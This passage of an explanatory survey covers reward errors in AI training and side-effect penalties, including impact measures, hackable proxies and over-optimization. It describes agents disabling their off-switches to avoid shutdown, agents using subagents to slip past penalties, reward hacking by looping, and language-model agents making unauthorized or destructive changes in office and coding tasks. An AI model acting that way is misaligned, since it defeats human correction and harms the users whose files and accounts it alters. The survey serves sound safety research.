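Now suppose the checker compares answers to its labels perfectly, but the labels for 20 of 100 questions are wrong. J is 1 for the other 80. For the 20 mislabeled questions, the checker rejects every right answer, and if half of the model's wrong answers match the false label, J is −0.5. The average J over all 100 questions is 0.7, higher than before, but training on the mislabeled questions rewards mistakes no matter how many answers the model samples.

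Training on one question also changes a model's answers to others, so wrong verdicts on some questions don't always ruin training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A reversed question rewards every wrong answer, and wrong answers vary, so these rewards probably push the model in different directions. But labels taken from the model's own mistakes reward errors it already tends to make. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model could produce the wrong answers so easily.

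Methods that correct for a known error rate don't solve this problem. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true error rate and saw no consistent improvement. They also found the problem in ordinary data. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals.

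J can also fall during training if the model learns to produce wrong answers that the checker passes. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain word. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first, J is 0.99. Once every answer contains it, J is zero, and training no longer favors correct answers over wrong ones. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy fell to 0.6% when the model was trained with a checker that passed any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

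A developer can estimate J by running the checker on answers already known to be right or wrong. If the checker passes 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 14 right and 14 wrong answers are enough to get the sign of J right 95% of the time. If those rates are 55% and 50%, the developer needs about 540 of each. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, since an estimate from the start can miss a checker mistake that the model learns to exploit.

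### What a correct ranking leaves out

A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still make training slow. Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this happens when rewards have low variance, meaning that the answers the model being trained is likely to give receive nearly equal scores. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores out can produce faster improvement.

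Suppose a model gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and the answers score a and b. In ordinary training, without GRPO's division by σ, the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p)(a − b), and the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)(a − b)². If p is 1/2, scores of 1 and 0 give a slope of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give a slope of 0.0025. Both pairs of scores rank A above B, but the model learns a hundred times more slowly from the second.

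Dividing by σ removes this difference in scale, but it can't help when all the answers in a group get the same reward. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer, and those groups give GRPO no training signal even with a perfect checker. If the model is right half the time, fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one language model and badly for another, depending on which answers each tends to give.

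Training on a correct comparison can make the preferred answer *less* likely. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies this problem in DPO and related methods. These methods train a model on "y beats z" by increasing the probability of y relative to that of z. The ratio of y's probability to z's can rise while both probabilities fall, if z's falls by a larger factor.

Suppose a model chooses equally among four replies to a complaint. Reply y contains one apology, z contains two, and the other two replies contain none. A judge correctly says that y is better than z. If the number of apologies is the only feature that training can adjust, the model learns to apologize less:

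| Reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| y, one apology | 25% | 15% |
| z, two apologies | 25% | 5% |
| Each reply with no apology | 25% | 40% |

The model is now nearly three times as likely to give y as z, as the judge wanted. But it gives a reply with no apology 80% of the time, and if those replies are worse than both y and z, training on a correct verdict has made the model worse. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a small update on "y beats z" raises y's probability relative to z's, but this doesn't imply that y becomes more likely overall. To prevent this mistake, the judge would also have to compare y with a reply with no apology.

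## Penalizing side effects

Training on verdicts of better and worse requires someone to give the verdicts. That is hard with side effects, because a robot crossing a room can do damage that its designers never thought to mention. Some researchers therefore measure how much an action changes things, whether for better or worse. The designer subtracts this number, called an *impact measure*, from the agent's reward. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the hope that avoiding large changes is an easier goal to give an AI system than the full range of human values.

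### Reward minus impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward, sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and aₜ is the agent's action. The designer compares the new state with the *baseline state* s′ₜ₊₁, d is the deviation between them, and β is the weight of the penalty.

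They illustrate the idea with a vase and an omelette. An agent in a hurry might break a vase in its way, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much someone wanted it. A penalty is more flexible. If breaking the vase or the eggs carries a penalty of 5, the shortcut is worth 1 and the omelette is worth 50, the agent will walk around the vase and still break the eggs.

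### Choosing the baseline state

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person, who will eat it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it touches the sushi. Because the world can't return to its starting state once the person has eaten, the agent takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

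The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Suppose instead that the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called *offsetting*.

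*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done everything it has done so far except its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase, when it also receives the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

The table shows what agents learned with each baseline when Krakovna and colleagues measured deviation by relative reachability, which the next part defines.

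| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so in both failures the penalty caused the bad behavior it was supposed to prevent.

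The stepwise baseline also has problems. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. The car is then not penalized for spilling coffee inside it, because the coffee would have spilled in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but nobody has a general method for finding such defaults. Naiff and Goel add that people sometimes want offsetting. For example, a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it again. Undoing a change from years ago is more dangerous, since people may have made plans that depend on it.

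Some effects are also delayed. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the designer simulates several steps of doing nothing, once after the action and once after the baseline action, and compares the results.

### Three measures of deviation

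The first two measures depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, the reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = the largest achievable average of γᴺ,

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

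*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ).

*Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the world, whose number is |S|:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

*Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of *auxiliary* goals, which are reward functions that the agent isn't trying to maximize. If Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could earn from state s by pursuing goal i, and there are n goals, then

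d = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ)|.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses this penalty. Breaking a factory machine lowers the attainable value of every goal that needs the machine. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended. The designers can then still correct a mistake in the reward.

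AUP puts only a small penalty on changes that are easy to reverse. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that if an agent can get between two states in at most k steps in either direction, the attainable value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.97 and k = 2, that limit is about 2, while an irreversible change could change the value by up to 33.

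### One broken vase or a hundred

Unreachability has its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so an action that breaks a hundred vases gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the consequences in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. But pushing it back would leave the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push.

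Suppose the world has 100 states. The route that pushes the box down takes 5 steps and makes 60 states unreachable, while the route that pushes it right takes 7 steps and makes 5 unreachable. The agent gains 50 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step, and receives a penalty with weight 10 once, when it moves the box.

| Push | Reward minus steps | With unreachability | With relative reachability |
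|---|---|---|---|
| Down, into the corner | 45 | 35 | 39 |
| To the right | 43 | 33 | 42.5 |

The unreachability penalty takes 10 points from both routes, so the agent still prefers the corner. A larger weight wouldn't help, because it would lower both totals equally. In the real experiment, Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty came close to the best possible score.

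So a yes-or-no signal of harm can lead an agent to the worse of two actions even when the signal is correct about both. Asking which push does *more* damage would rank them correctly, but the designer would still need some idea of the size of the difference to judge whether it is worth two extra steps.

### Counting losses or every change

Let d now be the baseline value of one auxiliary goal minus its value after the action. Relative reachability uses max(d, 0), which counts only losses. Attainable utility uses |d|, which also counts gains. A designer can combine either rule with either measure. The table compares the two rules for an agent with three auxiliary goals, using invented attainable values.

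| Action | Values after doing nothing | Values after acting | Average loss | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a machine | 10, 10, 10 | 4, 10, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairs a machine | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 16, 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Disables its off-switch | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last row shows the main argument for counting every change. If people are about to shut the agent down, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal. Avoiding shutdown is then only a gain, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld in their 2019 paper. An AUP agent that counted every change left its off-switch alone, but an otherwise identical agent that counted only losses disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with the inaction baseline.

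The second row illustrates the argument for counting only losses, since counting gains too would penalize repairing a machine as much as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that counting every change can discourage desirable changes more than counting only losses does. The added protection from counting gains may also be easy to evade. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can avoid a penalty on increasing its own abilities by giving those abilities to a *subagent*, a separate system it builds to act for it, because the penalty measures only what the agent itself can do. Using a subagent this way doesn't avoid a penalty on losing abilities.

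Counting only losses still doesn't show whether an action harms anyone, because the losses are in what the *agent* could achieve. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu et al., 2025) illustrates this in a gridworld inspired by the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child inside it. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal square, and a penalty for lowering the attainable values of random goals discourages it from smashing vats.

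In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the shortest route to the goal. Without the penalty, the agent rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, it rescued the person 0.3% of the time.

Tong and colleagues then judged the agent's effects from the trapped person's point of view. They added the average change in what the person could achieve under the same random goals to the agent's reward, so gains raised the reward and losses lowered it. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and when nobody was trapped, the agent still left 99.2% of the vats intact. The method worked in a world of 35 squares where the person's interests were obvious, and it assumes that having more options is always good for people.

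### Approximations

To compute relative reachability exactly, a designer needs to know how reachable every state is from every other, which is about a million pairs in a world with only a thousand states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment for side effects and concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. Researchers have since relied on several approximations.

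One approach is to sample the goals. In their 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues created each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 goals, but five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. They think this works because attainable values are correlated across goals, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

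Another is to *learn the values* from experience. The agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could earn for goal i after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty in the 2019 paper is

λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ is the weight. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Designers also truncate the rollouts. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead and compared attainable values only at the last step. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones, but this required a perfect simulator of a world without randomness.

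In 2020, Turner and colleagues went furthest, using a single random goal in SafeLife. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earns reward for creating gray cells or removing red ones. Its side effects are the damage it does to green patterns, which doesn't affect its reward.

Turner and colleagues first let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the grid into one number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward, although nobody had designed it to reflect green cells. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate the attainable values, and used its estimates to calculate the penalty for the rest of training. The table compares the results with those of the same training method without a penalty.

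| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty counted how many cells differed from the starting state. Agents with this penalty did less damage than AUP agents in two of these tasks, but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned nothing.

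These are good results for a penalty based on one arbitrary number, but it isn't clear why the penalty works. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. A different way of generating the random goal removed 48% of the side effects in the task with yellow cells and very few in the others. The agents were also tested on the same levels they had trained on.

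### Which errors change the agent's choice

An AUP agent ranks actions by their reward minus λ times their penalty. Some approximation errors change only the size of the penalty, while others also change which action ranks highest.

If an error multiplies every penalty by the same factor, the designer can cancel it by adjusting λ. For example, if all the penalties are twice as large as they should be, halving λ gives the same ranking of actions as the correct penalties would.

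A factor that varies from state to state causes more trouble. It preserves the order of the penalties within each state but changes how much reward the agent will give up to avoid them. The denominator in the 2019 formula is such a factor. In those gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was then exactly λ, even when finishing was harmless. At λ = 0.67, this reduced the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.33, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

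Random errors in the learned values create a bias toward doing nothing, because the absolute value turns errors in either direction into penalties. Suppose the estimated change in each goal has a bell-curve error with standard deviation σ. An action that changes nothing then gets an average penalty of 0.8σ, and one that changes every goal by σ gets 1.17σ. The two are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from σ to 0.37σ. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so it is favored over both. Averaging over more goals doesn't remove this bias.

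Other errors make a harmful action look harmless:

- *Rollouts that are too short.* In an example from the 2019 paper, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Comparing values after only one step gives a penalty of 1 for disabling it, because an agent that waits can still disable it on the next step. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The version of AUP that compared only one step ahead did disable its off-switch, except when λ was above 1.
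- *Goals that miss what matters.* If none of the sampled goals depends on vases, the penalty for breaking one is zero, and raising λ doesn't change that.

An agent can rank the penalties correctly and still choose the wrong action. Suppose action A has a reward of 10 and a penalty of 6, while B has a reward of 7 and a penalty of 2. With λ = 1, B scores 5 and A scores 4, so B is better. If an approximation lowers A's penalty to 3, A still has the larger penalty, but its score rises to 7 and the agent chooses it. An impact measure therefore needs to estimate the size of effects roughly accurately, even though it ignores whether they are good or bad.

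### Objections and replies

Critics object that the size of a change has little to do with how much it matters. Naiff and Goel recount an argument in which an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Attainable utility avoids this problem because it measures changes in what the agent can achieve rather than in matter, but its result depends on which goals the designer includes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to give some states more weight than others. That seems sensible, but it brings back some of the judgments about human values that impact measures were meant to avoid.

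Penalizing changes in *empowerment*, a single measure of how much an agent's actions can determine future states, doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, so a penalty on losing empowerment would miss the destroyed sushi. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance, so a penalty on *gaining* it might make an agent less competent as well as less dangerous.

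One worry about penalizing side effects is that a low-impact agent won't be useful. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the penalty was large enough. In 2019, Turner and colleagues proposed starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. The designer must then recognize when to stop reducing it, and a competitor may reduce it further or leave it out entirely.

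Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after acceptable ones. They also replace the attainable values with scores from several overseers, such as small language models. With qᵢ(s, a) for overseer i's score and a₀ for a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

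Having overseers rate actions against a baseline makes penalizing side effects practical for language-model agents, because nobody has to compute attainable values. On coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned model. But the penalty ignores direction, so an action that every overseer rates as much safer than the baseline is penalized as heavily as one that is more dangerous by the same amount. A very cautious baseline should make such cases rare.

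Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that impact measures require someone to observe the state of the world, which is feasible in a gridworld but not on the open internet. The paper proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take on its own. If sequences of T − 1 actions have proved very low-risk, regulators could allow T. This rule is easy to check, but it assumes that people have already ruled out harmful individual actions. That assumption is doubtful for an agent that can delete a whole directory with one command.

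### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly record whether side effects occurred, without estimating how large they were. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorized, and a program flags any others. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails fit the description. Forwarding either one without asking which the user meant counts as a violation.

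The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and 8.4% for the rest. It ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of the tasks. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes for which a majority of them reached a verdict.

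These figures measure how often agents exceed their authority, not how much harm they do. An unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as one violation, as does canceling a whole series of meetings. The study separately reports that about half of the runs with violations included one visible to people outside the organization. Requiring confirmation cut violations by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the violations were.

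In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in coding tasks. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends a second file to the first without duplicating the material if it is run twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user hadn't asked it to change. Recent agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the particular harm being tested for.

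Chen and colleagues had AI models rewrite tasks until an agent completed one and also caused harm, then kept the 150 best examples out of 1,046, so their finding doesn't mean that coding agents cause harm in most of their ordinary work. It is still worrying, because the agents in the final test were stronger than any used to build it and often caused harm on the same tasks.

A simpler safeguard is to label the tools that an agent uses. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels a tool "pure" if it only calculates, "read" if it looks something up, "write" if it makes a change that can be corrected, and "destructive" if it makes one that can't. Sending an email is destructive because it can't be taken back once people have read it. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive action. Small models learned this rule for the tools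 in their training data but followed it less reliably with new tools.

The labels avoid computing attainable values, and they work well for deciding when to ask. But they have the same weakness as unreachability, since deleting one calendar entry and refunding a large order are both labeled "destructive". They can also miss irreversible effects. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where just reading something permanently prevents them from making a change they could otherwise have made. Other recent tests of side effects count a read as a wasted step at worst.

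## How small errors of sign add up

Asking for confirmation before every destructive action guards against individual large mistakes. Harms too small to notice hardly matter in a single choice, but they can also add up to a large loss if the same error recurs thousands of times or if an optimizer searches for the options that the error makes look good.

### Repeating a biased judgment

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 small changes to a website. Each would lower the objective by 0.01, but the person judging them overestimates every effect by 0.02, so they estimate each change at +0.01 and approve it. Together, the approved changes lower the objective by 100.

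Random mistakes do much less damage. If 5,000 changes raised the objective by 0.01 and 5,000 lowered it by the same amount, a judge who got 51% of the signs right would approve about 2,550 good changes and 2,450 bad ones, for a net gain of 1. The biased judge's estimates may be more accurate, since they are never off by more than 0.02, but their errors are all in the same direction.

Judging the changes together can reveal harm that judging them separately misses. The same judge, still 0.02 too high, would estimate the bundle's effect at −99.98 and reject it. Judging the bundle also takes less data. If one measurement has a standard deviation of 1, getting the sign of a single change right with 95% probability takes about 27,000 measurements, while one measurement of the bundle is almost certain to show a large loss. This assumes that measuring the bundle is no noisier than measuring one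 change. Some online companies measure the combined effect by keeping a small group of users on the old version for months while everyone else gets every change, though this doesn't show which changes to undo.

### Choosing among mostly harmful options

A judge with no bias can also approve actions that are harmful on average, if most of the candidates are harmful. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, so only 2.3% of the candidates help. The judge's estimates have random errors with standard deviation 2, and the judge approves every action with a positive estimate, which is 31% of the candidates. The approved actions have an average estimated effect of +1.33, but their true average effect is −0.86, and only about 4% of them help.

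The errors vary four times as much as the effects, so a high estimate is mainly a sign of a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value behind a noisy score. For an action with estimate e, it is

m + (e − m) × v/(v + w),

where m is the mean of the true effects, v is their variance and w is the variance of the errors. In this example the formula gives −1 + (e + 1)/17, which is positive only if e is above 16. Estimates that high practically never occur.

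Repeating the measurements helps, but slowly:

| Measurements per action | Share approved | Average estimate, if approved | True average effect, if approved | Estimate needed to expect a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | +1.33 | −0.86 | 16 |
| 16 | 8% | +0.32 | −0.34 | 1 |
| 100 | 3% | +0.21 | +0.04 | 0.16 |

The judge can also avoid the harm by approving only actions whose estimates exceed the number in the last column. But calculating that number requires knowing how large the effects of such actions usually are, so the judge can no longer ignore magnitudes. Situations like this are probably common, since most changes to something that already works well don't improve it, as Google and Bing found in their experiments.

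### Earning rewards by going in circles

Even if every verdict is correct, their sum can be misleading. Suppose a robot can move from a state worth 0 to one worth 1, then to one worth 2, and then back to the first.

| Move | Change in value | Reward for the sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | +1 | +1 |
| From 1 to 2 | +1 | +1 |
| From 2 to 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Whole loop | 0 | +1 |

A robot rewarded only for the sign of each change can collect +1 per loop forever without ending up any better off. Stopping in the third state would be best, but it earns no further reward. The problem is worse in longer loops. If the robot climbs through ten states one at a time and then falls back to the bottom, each loop earns 9 − 1 = 8.

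In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for getting closer to a goal but not penalized for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* attributes many such failures to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up, as when a racing agent loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

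Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a cure in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the rewards along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because everything in between cancels. Any loop therefore earns zero. If γ is below 1, the discounted rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). The first term vanishes as T grows, and the second is the same whatever the agent does. A designer can therefore add these rewards to those for the real task without changing which behavior is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward changes the best behavior in at least some environments.

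The potentials don't have to be accurate. If the designer guesses 0, 5 and 6 for the three states instead of 0, 1 and 2, the rewards become +5, +1 and −6, which still add up to zero. So someone who knows only the order of the states can prevent loops by choosing any numbers in that order. Judging each move separately can cause loops, because those judgments need not come from a single set of numbers for the states.

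People who train an agent by hand usually tell it whether its actions were right or wrong. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Mark Ho, Michael Littman, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil had participants train a virtual dog to reach a house by staying on a path through a garden. Participants gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and while the dog learned in the other. The researchers tested whether people choose rewards for a learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible, or use rewards to communicate whether an action was right. Both experiments supported the second explanation.

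If people use praise to communicate, a reward-maximizing dog can exploit it by stepping off the path, accepting a mild punishment, and then collecting praise for coming back. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had found a similar problem in 2012. Human trainers tended to give positive rewards, so an agent that cared about distant rewards could do better by going in circles than by reaching the goal and ending the task. Their remedy was to make the agent discount future rewards heavily. Another remedy is to treat each verdict as information about the right action in that state. In the example with three states, the robot would then learn from the signs alone that it shouldn't leave the third.

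### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a human version of the problem in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may stay where he is or be paid $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never move down. At every step he seems to get $10,000 for nothing. Yet if he keeps going, he will end up in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

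Suppose he would pay 20k² dollars to be free of the pain at setting k. Then he does best to stop at 250, where he has earned $2.5 million and the pain is as bad for him as losing $1.25 million. At 500 the money and the pain cancel out, and at 1,000 he is $10 million worse off than when he started. The last step adds almost $40,000 worth of pain in exchange for $10,000. If he counts that added pain as zero because he can't feel the difference, he judges the step to be a net gain when it is a net loss.

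Quinn thought the man's preferences really were cyclic, and that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. In *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued that Quinn's reasoning was mistaken and that standard theories of rational choice don't lead to self-torture. The calculation above supports them if pain has a definite dollar equivalent, since an unnoticeable increase can still outweigh a gain of $10,000. The man could discover this by comparing settings far enough apart to feel the difference. Going from 200 to 250 earns $500,000 and adds pain equivalent to losing $450,000, while going from 250 to 300 earns the same amount and adds pain equivalent to losing $550,000.

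### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Errors can come from a judge or from the way someone adds up the verdicts, but an optimizer can also find them, because it looks for whatever scores best on a proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when improving a proxy can never make the objective worse. It defines a proxy as *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the objective.

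"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if an agent can use any stochastic policy, choosing its actions at random with any probabilities, only trivial proxies are unhackable. Either the proxy or the objective must be constant, so that it scores all policies equally, or both must rank all policies in the same order.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The proxy gives it 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, this proxy is unhackable. A set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy always contains more of the first two rooms, so it is worth at least as much to the owner even if only the other set includes the kitchen. But suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The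 first averages 0.5 on the proxy and the second scores 0, although the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

Even a slightly inaccurate proxy can rise while the objective falls, and the general reason is geometric. A policy determines how often an agent takes each action in each state, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. Suppose an agent spends x hours a day on one task and y on another, the objective is x + y, and the proxy is x + 0.9y. On a graph of x and y, policies with equal objective value lie on a straight line, as do policies with equal proxy value, but the two lines have slightly different slopes. Moving in some direction therefore raises the proxy and lowers the objective. For example, adding 0.95 hours of x and removing an hour of y changes the proxy by +0.05 and the objective by −0.05. Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so from any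 point inside it the agent can take a small enough step in that direction. Deterministic policies are isolated points, and there may be none in that direction.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, because those policies also fill a solid region. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which can fail if the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line.

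The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that training will find it. In the two-task example, an agent with a fixed number of hours does as well as possible on both measures by spending its whole day on x. Skalse and colleagues suggest that their definition may be too strict, and propose ignoring reversals smaller than some ε.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes up that idea for agents that plan using a learned model of their environment. It first proves that on any solid region of policies, an imperfect model ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round, unless the errors make no difference to the ranking or one of the models makes every policy equally good. It then calculates how large a reversal can be. Suppose each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and for any action the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next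 state. If the agent looks about H steps ahead, the paper's formula implies that the largest reversal is

δH(H − 1)/(1 + δ(H − 1)).

For δ = 0.001, this gives:

| Steps ahead | Largest reversal | Highest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 100 | 9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the model could make one plan look worse than another by 9 when it is actually better by 9. These are worst cases, so a typical error of the same size may do much less harm. But the possible harm at first grows with the square of the horizon, so a model that is safe for planning ten steps may not be safe for planning a thousand.

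### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a language model is optimized against a proxy. In place of human judgment, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

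They used two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d for this distance, and α and β for constants fitted to the data, the gold score rose and then fell according to these formulas:

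| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| The slope changes sign at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at that point | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| The whole gain is lost at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

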